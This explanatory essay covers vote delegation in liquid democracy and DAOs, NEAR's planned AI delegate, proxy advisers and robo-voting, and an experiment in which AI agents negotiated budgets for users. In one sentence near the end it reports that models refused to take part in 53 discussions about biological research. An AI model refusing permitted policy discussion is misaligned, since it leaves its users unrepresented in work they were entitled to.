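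The intuition comes from a group in which everyone knows the same expert and nobody else. Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time and each of several thousand others is right two-thirds of the time. As in smaller groups, delegating every vote to the expert makes the group less accurate. It is then right 80% of the time, whereas it would almost always be right if everyone voted directly.

Making delegation rarer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each voter has a 10% chance of delegating to the expert. If ordinary voters are right two-thirds of the time, 60% of all votes are still correct when the expert is wrong, and the group gets the right answer. But if they are right only 51% of the time, just 45.9% of votes are correct and the group repeats the expert's mistake. A large enough group would still have been right almost every time if everyone had voted directly.

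Voters who see only their own contacts can't tell these two groups apart. They can see that a contact is better informed, but not how many other people are delegating to that contact or how accurate the group would be without those delegations. A rule that never allowed delegation would do no harm but would also bring no benefit.

An organiser who can see all the delegations could, for instance, cap the number of votes any one person holds. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) proposes a gentler method, in which voters name several delegates they would accept and software chooses among them to keep the largest vote total any delegate holds small.

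### When the piles stay small enough

The impossibility result requires a rule to be safe in every possible network, including one where everybody knows the same expert. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021), first circulated as *In Defense of Liquid Democracy*, argues that delegation can work under more ordinary conditions. It assumes that anyone can delegate to anyone and that people's choices are partly random. Under these assumptions, delegation is very unlikely to do harm in a large group if it raises the average accuracy behind each vote and if the largest share of votes held by any one delegate shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

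A short calculation shows why the largest pile matters. Suppose there are n votes, the people who cast them judge independently, and nobody holds more than w. The standard deviation of the share of correct votes is then at most

½ √(w / n)

If the delegate with the most votes holds 25% of them, the share of correct votes could have a standard deviation of up to 25 percentage points. That limit falls to 5 points if the delegate holds 1%, and to 1.6 points at 0.1%. When votes are right 60% of the time on average, a limit of 1.6 points makes a wrong majority extremely unlikely.

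A delegate's pile of votes can stay small relative to the group even when many people delegate. Suppose half the voters delegate, each to a random person among all those better informed. The best-informed voter collects votes directly and through chains of delegation, but that voter's average pile grows only about as fast as the square root of the group's size. It is about 113 votes in a group of 10,000 (1.1%) and about 1,130 in a group of a million (0.1%). Delegation can also help when people choose delegates at random, as long as less accurate voters delegate more often, because their votes then move to people who are more accurate on average.

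The weak point is the assumption that people choose delegates at random. If people choose delegates because they are already well known, as Haase's followers did, votes will concentrate much more. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2025) offers a different defence, arguing that worries about passing votes along come from treating delegations as fixed. (Nitsche is one of the developers of LiquidFeedback.) A member who can withdraw a delegation after one bad vote is better off than someone who has given their vote away for good, but only if the member notices the bad vote.

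### Delegation where money is at stake

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, provide more recent evidence. Their members hold digital tokens and vote on matters such as spending shared funds or changing the software that runs a blockchain. Members usually get votes in proportion to the tokens they hold, and can typically delegate those votes to anyone.

Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki studied 18 DAOs, covering more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals, and found that members delegated about 17% of voting power. Small token holders were more likely to delegate than large ones, and delegations were concentrated on the most popular delegates. But Hall concludes in *Liquid democracy in the wild* that the most basic obstacle is low participation, not excessive delegation.

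Popularity also depends on what people see first. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) examined five blockchain projects and the discussion forums of 14 DAOs, and reports that a few highly ranked delegates gather disproportionate influence whether or not their views match the community's. Someone who picks the first name on a list has, in a sense, let the list's designer choose their delegate. An assistant preinstalled by a phone maker would have an advantage similar to that of the first delegate listed.

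Large delegates don't always use their votes. In November 2026, EMURGO and Yoroi, two delegates on the Cardano blockchain, together held the voting power of 601 million of its coins. They said they would abstain on most requests for treasury money until they stepped down at the end of the month, according to DRepTalk's *EMURGO and Yoroi plan to deregister as DReps on 30 November*. Anyone who had delegated to them and missed the announcement had no say in those requests.

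Paying delegates to study proposals does not guarantee honest votes. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, model delegates who can spend effort studying a proposal and care only about their pay and effort. Sharing a budget among them proportionally leaves them indifferent between voting honestly and voting some other way. Paying only those on a large enough winning side can give them a reason to vote honestly, but they may also settle into voting dishonestly together. If one outcome looks likelier from the start, no payment rule makes honesty strictly the best choice at every level of effort.

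Delegation can also help voters who want to damage the organisation. Suppose a DAO has 100 well-meaning members and 20 hostile ones, and nobody can tell them apart. Voting takes effort, so only 30 of the well-meaning members vote, but all 20 hostile members do. The well-meaning members win by 30 to 20. Now the DAO allows delegation, and 15 of those 30 delegate instead, along with the 70 who never voted. If their 85 votes are split evenly among the 35 people still voting, the hostile members win by about 69 to 51. If there were only 5 hostile members, they would lose with or without delegation. Delegation is therefore most dangerous when hostile members are too few to win a direct vote but numerous enough to receive a large share of the delegated votes.

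### The AI delegates that NEAR planned

The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, planned to let members delegate their votes to an AI. Its governance system, House of Stake, lets people lock up NEAR tokens to get voting power. The NEAR Foundation's *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap* proposed "archetypes", AI delegates that would each represent a major cluster of opinion. Members could then turn an archetype into a digital twin with a private memory. The draft scheduled the twins for early 2026.

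The final version, the NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap*, narrowed this to a single AI delegate, also due in early 2026. It would vote using evaluations from a shared dashboard, which rated proposals for clarity, completeness and fit with NEAR's priorities. Members could later copy the delegate and adapt it, for example by adding their own private data. Copies that relied on the same evaluations would share any mistakes in them, so a hundred delegates might all vote the same way.

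One person replied on the forum that it was too early to give an agent much voting power and suggested a limit. In the discussion of the draft, Jack Laing, who wrote the roadmap, expected it to take years before AI delegates held most of the voting power, "if ever".

In late 2025, the NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Dashboard (Alpha)* announced the release of a test version of the dashboard, which summarised proposals, screened them and answered questions. The announcement promised a preview of the AI delegate by the end of the year, but the team soon stopped adding features so it could improve the existing ones. A post about a research partnership with Stanford still described House of Stake as "actively developing verifiable AI delegates".

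After that, neither the NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap* for 2026 nor the program that House of Stake published for April to December listed the delegate. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that an AI delegate has ever voted there. The closest thing is a NEAR tutorial for developers on building an agent that reads a DAO's manifesto and uses a language model to vote on proposals.

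Human delegation in House of Stake has been limited too. By March 23, 2026, only 139 of the 425 addresses that had locked tokens had delegated to someone else. Some delegates held a lot of voting power but rarely voted. The organisation had endorsed 11 delegates after a selection process, but only 5 had attracted more than one outside supporter, and it paused the scheme.

In November 2026, House of Stake voters backed a proposal to lower the maximum rate at which the network issues new tokens from 2.5% to 1.6% a year, as EconoTimes' *NEAR House of Stake Voters Back Proposed Issuance Cut to 1.6%* (2026) reports. The change would avoid issuing a projected 11.8 million tokens, worth about $43 million at that day's price. An AI delegate with enough voting power could influence decisions of this size.

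### Concentration without delegation

If NEAR had launched its delegate, anyone could have looked up how much voting power it held, just as Kling and colleagues could count the Pirate Party's 38 largest delegates. AI proxies can concentrate influence without leaving such a record. Suppose 10,000 people each have their own proxy, and 5,000 of the proxies run on one provider's model. The organiser sees 10,000 voters with one vote each. Nobody has delegated a vote to the provider, but an update to its model could change thousands of votes at once.

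AI proxies also lack the restraints that seem to have worked on the Pirate Party's delegates. Party members could see how a delegate had voted and withdraw their votes. A user can check their own proxy's votes but can't see whether half a million others shifted in the same direction that week. Concentration also doesn't fade as more people join, unlike in the models used to defend liquid democracy. A provider whose model serves half the voters has half the votes behind it, whether the group has a thousand voters or a million.

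The Banzhaf index, which Kling and colleagues applied to the Pirate Party's delegates, measures this influence by how often each bloc is pivotal, because size alone is a poor measure. A bloc is pivotal in a winning combination of blocs if the combination would not have enough votes to win without it. The bloc's share of power is the number of combinations in which it is pivotal, divided by the sum of these counts for all blocs.

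Suppose the proxies of three providers cast 50%, 30% and 20% of the votes, each provider's proxies all vote alike, and winning takes more than half. Three combinations win: the largest provider with the second, the largest with the third, and all three together. The largest provider is pivotal in all three, meaning they would lose without it, and each of the others is pivotal in one. This makes the shares of power 60%, 20% and 20%. The provider with 30% of the votes has no more power than the one with 20%, because each needs only the largest provider's support to win.

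Small changes in market share can greatly change how much voting power each provider has. If the largest provider grew to 51%, it would have all the power. If it shrank to 49% and the others had 31% and 20%, any two providers could win together, so each would have a third of the power.

### A default shared by part of one bloc

All of a provider's proxies would vote alike only in an extreme case. They would have to ignore all information about their users, and on a question that divides those users 60 to 40, they would misrepresent at least 40% of them. Even imperfect proxies do better than that. The models in Fulay and colleagues' experiment usually departed from their default when they predicted Republicans' votes. A provider's proxies may also vote differently because they run on different models or because users give them different instructions.

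But a provider can change the result without controlling a full bloc. Suppose 60% of each provider's users favor A, and a share d of the largest provider's proxies cast a default vote for B. All other proxies vote as their users would. Support for A is then

0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 × d = 0.6 − 0.3d

This falls to one half when d is one third, and B wins if d is higher. One third of that provider's proxies is one sixth of all proxies, which is also the tipping point when every proxy runs on one provider's model. The table shows the tipping point for each provider if only that provider had a default for B.

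| Provider's share of votes | Banzhaf share of power with full blocs | Proxies that must default if 60% favor A | Proxies that must default if 55% favor A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 33% | 18% |
| 30% | 20% | 56% | 30% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% | 45% |

The two smaller providers have equal power when each votes as a full bloc, but the one with 30% of the votes can change the result with a much smaller share of its proxies defaulting. In a close vote, even the smallest provider could reverse the result while most of its proxies were faithful to their users.

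Defaults in opposite directions would partly cancel out. If half of the largest provider's proxies defaulted to B and half of the other providers' proxies defaulted to A, support for A would be 55%. But models from different companies often share defaults, in which case the effects would add up.

The Banzhaf index can't show this, because it is based on blocs voting independently and being equally likely to vote either way. The Pirate Party's votes didn't fit those assumptions. Users approved proposals about 71% of the time on average, close to the two-thirds usually needed, so results were often near the threshold and the index understated delegates' potential power. Kling and colleagues got the best fit from an index based on voters sharing a common, usually favorable, leaning on each proposal. The Banzhaf index would need a similar correction if providers had similar defaults. It also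 doesn't count votes that change a reward model's scores without changing the winner.

An organiser could require every proxy to declare which model it runs on, then cap each provider's total weight. Bringing the largest provider down from 50% to 40% of the total would mean counting each of its users' votes as two-thirds of a vote. The three providers would then have equal power if each voted as a bloc, but the largest provider's tipping point would rise only from 33% to 42%. The cap would also have a drawback that a cap on human delegates avoids. People whose delegate has reached the cap can choose another or vote for themselves, whereas these users would lose a third of their vote because their assistant is popular, even if it represented them perfectly.

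## Proxy advisers: how many investors follow them, and whether the advice serves them

If many AI proxies run on one provider's model, thousands of votes depend on one company's choices. Shareholder voting has worked in a similar way for decades. Two proxy advisers, ISS (Institutional Shareholder Services) and Glass Lewis, advise investors on how to vote their shares, and together they have more than 90% of the American market. Researchers have compared their recommendations with millions of votes, which provides good evidence on how many investors follow the advice automatically, and some evidence on how much it changes results and whether investors get the votes they would have wanted.

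### Why funds buy advice

A company's shares usually carry votes at its annual meeting. People who save through a mutual fund don't cast these votes themselves, because the fund owns the shares and votes for them. Shareholders elect directors, approve the auditor and give their opinion of executives' pay in an advisory "say-on-pay" vote. They also vote on proposals from other shareholders, such as a request that the company disclose its lobbying. A manager with stakes in thousands of companies therefore has an enormous number of votes to cast. Vanguard voted on nearly 169,000 items in 2018, according to Matsusaka and Shu (2023), in *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*

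American rules push funds to vote on all these items. Lux, Choe and Terry (2026), in *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors*, trace the demand for advice partly to a 2003 regulation that requires investment managers to have a policy for voting in their clients' interests, and mutual funds to publish their votes. But most funds gain little from studying a proposal. The median fund family held 0.08% of a company in the data that Matsusaka and Shu (2022) used for *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?*. A fund with a stake that small hardly ever decides a vote, and even if its vote improved the company, the fund's returns would barely rise. Following a proxy adviser is a cheap way to show the regulator that the fund takes its voting duty seriously.

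Advisers also sell software for casting votes, and many funds may value it more than the advice. Matsusaka and Shu cite an estimate that ISS charges an average of $69,000 for advice alone and $161,000 for casting votes.

*Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2024) describes how Glass Lewis's software fills in a fund's ballot with the recommended votes before each meeting. Someone at the fund can change the votes, but if nobody does, the software can submit the ballot automatically, usually four days before the meeting. The fund therefore only has to act if it wants to depart from the advice.

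This convenience may affect how funds vote. Shu (2024), in *The proxy advisory industry*, looked at funds that bought advice from both ISS and Glass Lewis. Those that voted through ISS's software agreed with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those that used Glass Lewis's agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. But some funds may have chosen the software of the adviser they already preferred.

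### How many funds follow the advice automatically

Robo-voting means following a proxy adviser's recommendations on practically every item without review. Researchers can't see whether anyone at a fund reviewed a ballot, so they infer robo-voting from very high agreement with the adviser. Matsusaka and Shu's 2023 study covered more than 65 million votes that 14,582 mutual funds cast between 2008 and 2021. They identified each fund's adviser from the format of its vote-reporting form. They counted a fund family, meaning all the funds of one management company, as a robo-voter if at least 99% of its votes in a year matched the recommendations.

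About a third of fund families were robo-voters in 2021. Of all families, 22% closely followed ISS, 4% followed Glass Lewis, and 6% followed the companies' own management. With a stricter cutoff of 99.9% agreement, a fifth of families were robo-voters.

These families tended to be small, however, and robo-voters accounted for only about 2% of shares voted in recent years. They could rarely have changed the result, since their share of the vote exceeded the winning margin in fewer than 2% of elections.

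Matsusaka and Shu consider their estimates low. They left out pension funds, which they suspect robo-vote a great deal. They also missed partial robo-voting, in which a fund studies a few issues and follows its adviser on the rest. Nor did they cover hedge funds and private wealth managers. Iliev and Lowry (2026) found that such institutional managers, who are free not to vote, vote shares worth twice as much as those voted by mutual funds. If they robo-voted at the same rate as mutual funds, the robo-voted share would triple to about 6%.

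An average over all votes can also hide proxy advisers' influence on close ones, where it matters most. Most votes are director elections, usually with no rival candidate. Votes on shareholder proposals are closer, and Lux and colleagues cite a finding that nearly a quarter of these proposals passed or failed by a margin of 10% or less in the years before 2019.

Critics of the industry give more alarming figures. The American Council for Capital Formation, a think tank with corporate funding, counted 175 investment managers, with over $5 trillion in assets, that agreed with ISS more than 95% of the time (*The Realities of Robo-Voting*, 2018). Paul Rose, a law professor, found 114 investors, with about $5 trillion, that agreed with ISS or Glass Lewis at least 99.5% of the time in 2020.

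A cutoff of 95% is too low to identify robo-voters. Lux and colleagues estimate that about 95% of ballot items are routine, and that advisers, management and investors nearly all agree on them. An investor who agreed with ISS on those items and rejected its advice on all the others would still agree with it 95% of the time. The investor would have to follow ISS on four-fifths of the contested items to reach 99%, and on nine-tenths to reach 99.5%. Rose's count is therefore better evidence of robo-voting, but total assets are a poor measure of voting power because they can include bonds, which carry no votes.

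### How many votes a recommendation moves

Even perfect agreement with an adviser doesn't prove that the adviser influenced the vote. If a company doubles its chief executive's pay after a terrible year, ISS and its clients may object for the same reason. ISS has used this argument to play down its own influence. To test it, researchers need recommendations that differ for reasons unrelated to the merits of the proposals.

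Under its rules for 2010 and 2011, ISS examined a company's executive pay in depth only if its shareholders' returns were below the industry median over both one year and three years. In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko and Shen (2016) found that ISS was more likely to oppose pay at companies just below this cutoff than at similar companies just above it.

In Malenko and Shen's graphs, ISS's opposition was about 20 percentage points more common just below the cutoff than just above it, and average shareholder support was about 5 points lower. Since there were only about 20 extra negative recommendations per 100 companies, each must have lowered support at its own company by about 25 points (5 divided by 0.20) to bring the average down by 5.

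A statistical analysis of the 403 proposals closest to the cutoff gave about the same result. The cutoff itself doesn't seem to have turned shareholders against proposals, because support didn't drop there in 2012, when ISS no longer used the rule, and it didn't drop there in votes on directors either. But 403 proposals are too few for a precise estimate, and the effect could differ for other kinds of vote.

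Across all 2,020 pay votes in the sample, average support was 93.2% when ISS recommended a vote for the package and 68.9% when it recommended a vote against. This 24-point gap is almost the same as the estimated effect of the recommendation. If investors who did their own research had tended to object to the same pay packages as ISS, their objections would have made the gap larger than the effect. ISS's recommendations may therefore have been largely unrelated to what those investors found.

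Shu's comparison of funds covers more kinds of vote. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 percentage points more likely than other investors to vote against that director. For Glass Lewis, the difference was 13 points. Clients may have had different views to begin with, so in an earlier version of the study, Shu (2020) also followed funds that switched. Agreement with ISS in contested director elections rose by about 22 points among 32 fund families that joined its voting software and fell by about 20 points among 46 that left.

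Other estimates are lower. Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, concluded that an ISS recommendation shifts 6% to 10% of votes, after controlling for other company facts that matter to investors. Gosling (2020), in *Better not to vote than to vote in ignorance (short version)*, reviewed several studies and estimated the effect of ISS's opposition at 10 to 25 percentage points, about half the opposition companies typically face in such cases. Larcker and Tayan (2024) consider the size of the influence unsettled.

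Lux and colleagues stress a comparison between institutions and individual investors, few of whom see ISS's advice. When ISS opposed a proposal, support was 50.7 points lower among institutions but only 1.8 points lower among individuals. But individuals may not have studied the proposals at all, so their votes are a weak guide to how institutions would have voted without ISS.

Even the low estimates are well above the 2% of shares that robo-voters cast. Robo-voting may be far more common outside mutual funds, but partial reliance probably explains much of the gap. An investor that makes its own decisions on mergers but follows ISS on pay would not be counted as a robo-voter. Counting only the AI proxies whose users never check them could miss influence in the same way, because users who correct their proxies on a few subjects may accept the default on everything else.

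An adviser can also matter without changing the result of a vote. Only 29 of the 256 pay packages that ISS opposed in Malenko and Shen's sample failed to get a majority, and the votes weren't binding. But most companies change their pay practices when more than 20% to 30% of votes go against them. The size of a majority matters in the same way when votes train a reward model.

### Whether funds get the votes they want

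Some researchers judge advice by whether it raises the value of companies, and their results are mixed. Gosling describes a study of close votes in which share prices rose when the side favored by the most engaged investors won, but the price changes were unrelated to ISS's recommendations. In another study, ISS's opposition to a pay package predicted poor performance later, except at companies whose financial year ends in December, which are three-quarters of the total. Those companies hold their meetings in the busy season, when ISS relies more on temporary staff.

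A machine-learning adviser did better by this standard in *The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026). After adjusting for normally expected returns, share returns around the vote were about 1 percentage point higher when shareholders voted as the model recommended than when they did not.

But some funds accept lower returns for the sake of the environment or human rights, and advice that maximized company value would misrepresent them. In their 2022 paper, Matsusaka and Shu therefore asked whether advice led funds to vote as they would have after doing their own research. The same test applies to an AI proxy that is claimed to vote as its user would if better informed.

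Matsusaka and Shu used about 6 million votes by 155 fund families from 2004 to 2017. They counted a family as informed about a company if it had downloaded the company's meeting documents from the regulator's website before voting. They measured how far the votes of informed families differed from those of families that had neither the documents nor advice, then checked whether the votes of ISS's and Glass Lewis's clients differed in the same direction.

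On nine of ten common issues, such as requiring an independent chair or disclosing lobbying, informed families were less supportive than uninformed ones, by an average of 24.5 points. ISS's clients differed in the opposite direction from informed families on seven of the ten issues, while Glass Lewis's clients differed in the same direction on six. Across all items, including director elections, clients and informed families differed in the same direction 47% of the time for ISS and 54% for Glass Lewis.

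Glass Lewis's 54% and ISS's 47% are both close to the 50% that a coin toss would give, so neither adviser seems to have been a good substitute for research. The comparison may also inflate both figures slightly. It measures information and advice against the same uninformed families, so an unusual vote by those families can make both appear to push in the same direction. The evidence against ISS is clearer on particular issues, such as lobbying proposals, where its advice and the funds' own research pointed in opposite directions 72% of the time.

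The main weakness is that funds choose when to do research, so a fund family that downloads documents may be more sympathetic to management from the start. To allow for this, Matsusaka and Shu compared votes by the same family in the same year at companies it had and hadn't researched. The gap shrank, but informed votes were still less supportive on nine issues. When they also allowed for differences between individual proposals, the gap was statistically significant on only four issues, though it remained significant for all ten together. Results for funds that changed advisers because another company had bought them were in the same direction, but there were only 19 of these funds.

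### Who might want to steer the advice

Matsusaka and Shu suggest that even if ISS's advice moved votes away from what funds wanted, most funds kept buying it because they mainly wanted cheap voting software and evidence for the regulator. Socially responsible funds, which pursue social goals as well as returns, cared much more about the recommendations. They cast only about 5% of the votes in the data, but if they could persuade ISS to support a proposal, they would gain the votes of its robo-voters too. ISS could accommodate them with little risk of losing its other clients. Doing so would be a form of capture, since a small group would control many votes through the adviser.

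Two findings fit this explanation. Socially responsible funds supported the ten common issues more than other funds did, and ISS's advice usually moved votes in the direction those funds favored. Matsusaka and Shu (2021) also note, in a summary of the work, that some of these funds sponsored an initiative whose listed goals included winning proxy advisers' support for shareholder resolutions.

But this evidence doesn't show that pressure changed any recommendation. ISS may have already shared these funds' views, or followed the views of its clients in general. Shu found that advisers were more likely to change a recommendation after many investors had disagreed with it, which could be a healthy response to feedback. Matsusaka and Shu's explanation, which they call provisional, remains a conjecture.

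Companies also have reasons to influence ISS. ISS sells consulting services to some of the companies whose proposals it judges, although it says a "firewall" separates the two businesses. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) used a language model to look for departures from ISS's published rules. For each of more than 5,000 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021, they gave Meta's Llama 3.3 the relevant ISS guideline and the arguments on both sides, then asked whether to vote for or against the proposal.

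The model agreed with ISS about 74% of the time, according to the researchers' summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute. The figure varies between versions of the paper, and one abstract gives 79%. ISS supported over 70% of shareholder proposals in 2016 and 2017, according to figures in Lux and colleagues' review, so always voting "for" would have matched ISS nearly as often in those years.

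Agreement was higher where the guidelines were explicit, but the guidelines have become vaguer. In 2010, fewer than 15% of the guidelines that applied to these proposals left the decision to ISS's analysts, case by case. By 2021, nearly 45% did. Guidelines that leave more room for judgment make it harder for an outsider to tell whether ISS has followed them.

Some companies had hired outside consultants to advise them on governance, which can include how to deal with proxy advisers. At these companies, the model was significantly more likely to support a shareholder proposal that ISS opposed. Management nearly always opposes shareholder proposals, so ISS's advice favored management more than the model's did in these cases.

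Lee and Souther don't claim that the companies bought ISS's support. The consultants may have had no connection with ISS, and they may have helped companies give ISS useful information that wasn't in the text the model read. Companies that hire consultants may also differ from those that don't in other ways. The study is more useful for finding recommendations that deserve a closer look than for showing what went wrong with them.

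The two studies suggest pressure in opposite directions, from activists and from management. Both kinds of pressure could be real, because anyone who cares about a result has a reason to lobby an adviser that can move a fifth of its clients' votes. People would have a similar reason to lobby the company behind a widely used AI proxy.

### Cheap advice and custom policies

Defenders of robo-voting argue that it lets funds that can't afford to study every item express their preferences cheaply. This is reasonable if the advice is good and matches the fund's aims, because following a better-informed adviser can work better than guessing.

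Cheap advice can also discourage research. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) shows in a mathematical model that shareholders rely too much on an adviser with poor information and do too little research of their own. If the adviser's information is precise, shareholders may instead use the advice too little, because the adviser limits its sales to keep profits high.

Gosling argues that uninformed investors should abstain instead, and that regulators should stop treating every vote as a sign of responsible ownership. The model in *How Proxy Adviser Competition Affects the Quality of Advice* gives another reason to allow abstention. Suppose informed funds oppose a proposal by 30 votes to 25, and uninformed funds hold another 10 votes. The proposal fails if the uninformed funds abstain, but passes by 35 to 30 if they have to vote and all follow an adviser that supports it.

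A better defense is that many clients receive custom advice instead of the standard advice. They give the adviser a custom policy, a set of rules such as "support proposals for an independent chair", and the adviser applies it to each ballot. Hu and colleagues studied about 25,000 funds at 333 institutions that used Glass Lewis's software from 2011 to 2017, and found that around 80% of the funds had custom advice. ISS reports that clients used custom policies for about 86% of the shares it processed for them in 2022.

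Hu and colleagues couldn't see the custom recommendations, so they looked at ballots that the software seemed to have submitted automatically, which should contain whatever the adviser recommended to each fund. The table shows how often these ballots matched Glass Lewis's standard advice on every item.

| Type of ballot | Funds with standard advice | Funds with custom advice |
|---|---|---|
| All ballots | 95.4% | 74.5% |
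| At least one environmental or social proposal | About 95% | 58.6% |
| At least one governance proposal | About 95% | 62.6% |

The figures for standard advice are below 100% because people submitted some ballots by hand on the same day. The gap of about 21 points suggests that custom advice differed from standard advice on at least a fifth of ballots, mostly where investors hold conflicting views.

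The share of individual votes that differed could be much smaller. If each ballot has ten items and custom advice changes one item on a fifth of ballots, 98% of the recommendations stay the same. Some custom policies also make only a few changes to the standard policy. But the changes are on the issues that divide investors, where representing a client accurately matters most.

A fund that sets its own rules for custom advice and then submits every ballot unread may not be counted as a robo-voter, because its votes may differ often enough from the standard advice. The average fund submitted only 36% of its ballots by hand, so automatic voting is much more common than the robo-voting figures suggest. It is also less worrying when the fund has chosen the rules.

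Custom advice seems to help funds use their attention well. Funds with custom policies voted by hand more selectively than other funds, concentrating on contested meetings. Some set alerts for particular subjects. Funds can also treat a difference between the standard and custom recommendations as a sign that an item needs a closer look. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that a ban on automatic submission could backfire, because funds that had to review every ballot would have less time for the important ones.

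The data cover only Glass Lewis's clients and identify which funds had custom advice in 2022, after the votes took place. They also don't show whether funds with custom policies voted as they would have after studying each proposal. Still, demand for custom advice is strong enough that Glass Lewis plans to drop its standard recommendations in 2027.

### Small funds and ordinary users

The finding that robo-voters rarely decide results depends on how few shares they hold. They make up a third of fund families but vote only about 2% of shares. Votes are counted by share, and large investors mostly make their own decisions. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies' meetings, and all three have staff who study contested proposals. When ISS backed over 70% of shareholder proposals in 2016 and 2017, four of the largest managers supported only 14%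 to 33% of them.

An alignment process that gives each user one vote has no such counterweight. If only 2% of users had proxies that cast the model's default vote, those votes would rarely change the result either. But a shared default can overturn a 60% majority once more than a sixth of the votes follow it. AI proxies could vote for most participants, including people who would otherwise have voted themselves.

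The reasons for relying on an intermediary do apply to AI agents. A user's single vote would matter even less than a small fund's, and people would probably choose an assistant for its help with email or shopping, much as funds choose an adviser for its software. A provider whose agents voted badly might therefore lose few customers. Most users would probably leave a pre-filled ballot unchanged, as most people on Habermolt did with their agents' opinions.

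AI proxies could represent their users more faithfully by adopting custom policies. A user could approve a few rules in advance, such as "prefer shorter answers unless the question is medical", for the proxy to apply. The proxy could also compare its vote with the model's default vote and ask the user about important disagreements. But a fund's stewardship team writes its policy with professional knowledge of the subject, while many users would have no settled view on how an AI should behave. If the proxy filled the gaps with its own assumptions, it would be casting the default vote again.

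Replacing human advisers with AI wouldn't remove a shared slant either. JPMorgan has already replaced outside advisers with an AI system for its own voting. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, an analysis by the communications consultancy Kekst CNC, tested how major language models would advise shareholders in contested board elections from 2023 to 2025. The models were more likely than ISS and Glass Lewis had been to side with activists against the existing board. Investors who each switched to a different model could therefore still see their votes shift in the same direction.

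Such a slant would also be harder to detect among AI proxies. Researchers could study robo-voting because mutual funds must publish their votes, and could check ISS's recommendations because ISS publishes its guidelines. An organiser that accepted proxies' votes would need to record which model cast each vote, what rules the user had approved, and whether the user had looked at the ballot.

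## Agents that negotiated AI safety budgets for 746 people

When AI agents discuss a policy before anyone writes it, a user's influence can also depend on how their agent argues, whereas a share carries the same vote however well its owner argues. In a 2026 proof of concept, Anthis and colleagues, at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, measured this influence in thousands of discussions among agents representing simulated people, then had 746 real people try the process.

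### From interview to budget

The researchers first had agents write rules in ordinary language, which produced almost no disagreement. In 1,000 discussions about governing swarms of AI agents, the model that wrote the policy always stopped at the earliest point allowed, because the agents already agreed. Of the resulting policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action. Simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of cases when they judged their own group's policy, and in 69% when they judged one from a group they had no part in. Like the opinions on Habermolt, the policies were often much the same whoever the agents represented.

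The researchers therefore switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. Each group divides 100% of a budget among four priorities on one of six topics. On privacy, for example, the priorities are requiring consent before companies use personal data for AI, restricting government surveillance, using as little personal data as possible, and paying people for the use of their data.

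Each agent first interviews its user. It describes the priorities, asks how to distribute the money, and then asks two follow-up questions, but it doesn't ask for percentages. Five agents then discuss the budget in rounds, each sending one message per round. An agent must not invent views for its user, but it may change position if another agent refutes the user's reasons. After each round, a separate model called the Policy Writer drafts a budget, which the agents argue about in the next round. The last draft becomes the group's policy. Nobody votes, so an agent can help its user only by persuading the Policy Writer or the other agents.

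### What gave an agent more influence

To measure influence, Anthis and colleagues compared the budget a person wanted before the discussion with the group's final budget. They added up the absolute differences on the four priorities and halved the total to get the total variation distance, then subtracted this from 100 to get a similarity score. Suppose a person wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group splits it equally. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 100 − 20 = 80, meaning the two budgets agree on where 80% of the money goes.

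A group might have chosen an equal split without the agent, so a score of 80 doesn't show that the agent had any effect. Other groups' budgets provide a baseline. In one run of the experiment, simulated people's preferred budgets had an average similarity of 75.0 to their own group's result and 68.8 to the results of other groups on the same topic. Having an agent in the discussion therefore raised similarity by about 6.2 points.

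The main run had 5,947 discussions, after the researchers dropped 53 in which models refused to discuss biological research. The agents represented 368 simulated people, whose life stories a language model had written. The researchers randomized six factors. Four were instructions from the user: how long the agent's messages should be, how cooperative and how analytical it should be, and whether it should ask for specific percentages. The other two were the agent's place in the speaking order and the model it ran on. A second run of 6,000 discussions used only Google's Gemini models. Every factor except analytical style had a significant effect in both runs. The table gives the effects in the Gemini run.

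| Change | Effect on similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | +3.4 |
| Cooperativeness of 1 out of 10 instead of 10 | +3.1 |
| Asking for the user's preferred percentages instead of giving no numbers | +2.5 |
| Asking for exaggerated percentages instead of giving no numbers | +2.1 |
| Speaking last in each round instead of first | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +1.3 |
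| Analytical arguments instead of emotional ones | No significant effect |

(The first two figures assume that the average effect per word and per step holds across the whole range.)

These effects are small on a 100-point scale but large compared with the 6.2 points gained from taking part at all. If the effects simply add up, a user whose agent writes five-word messages, is as cooperative as possible, gives no numbers and speaks first would get a group budget with a similarity of about 69.2 to the one they want, barely above the 68.8 for people with no agent in the discussion. An agent that writes 100 words, refuses to compromise, asks for its user's exact percentages and speaks last would raise the similarity to about 79.9.

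Differences between companies' models were larger than those within the Gemini family. In the main run, agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and agents based on Mistral Large had the least. Agents based on the other three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, did not differ significantly from one another.

Exaggerating was no better than asking for the right amount, and in the main run it was significantly worse. The Policy Writer may have discounted extreme demands. But the exaggerating agents also had instructions to wait for the first draft before asking for numbers, so the delay could explain the difference.

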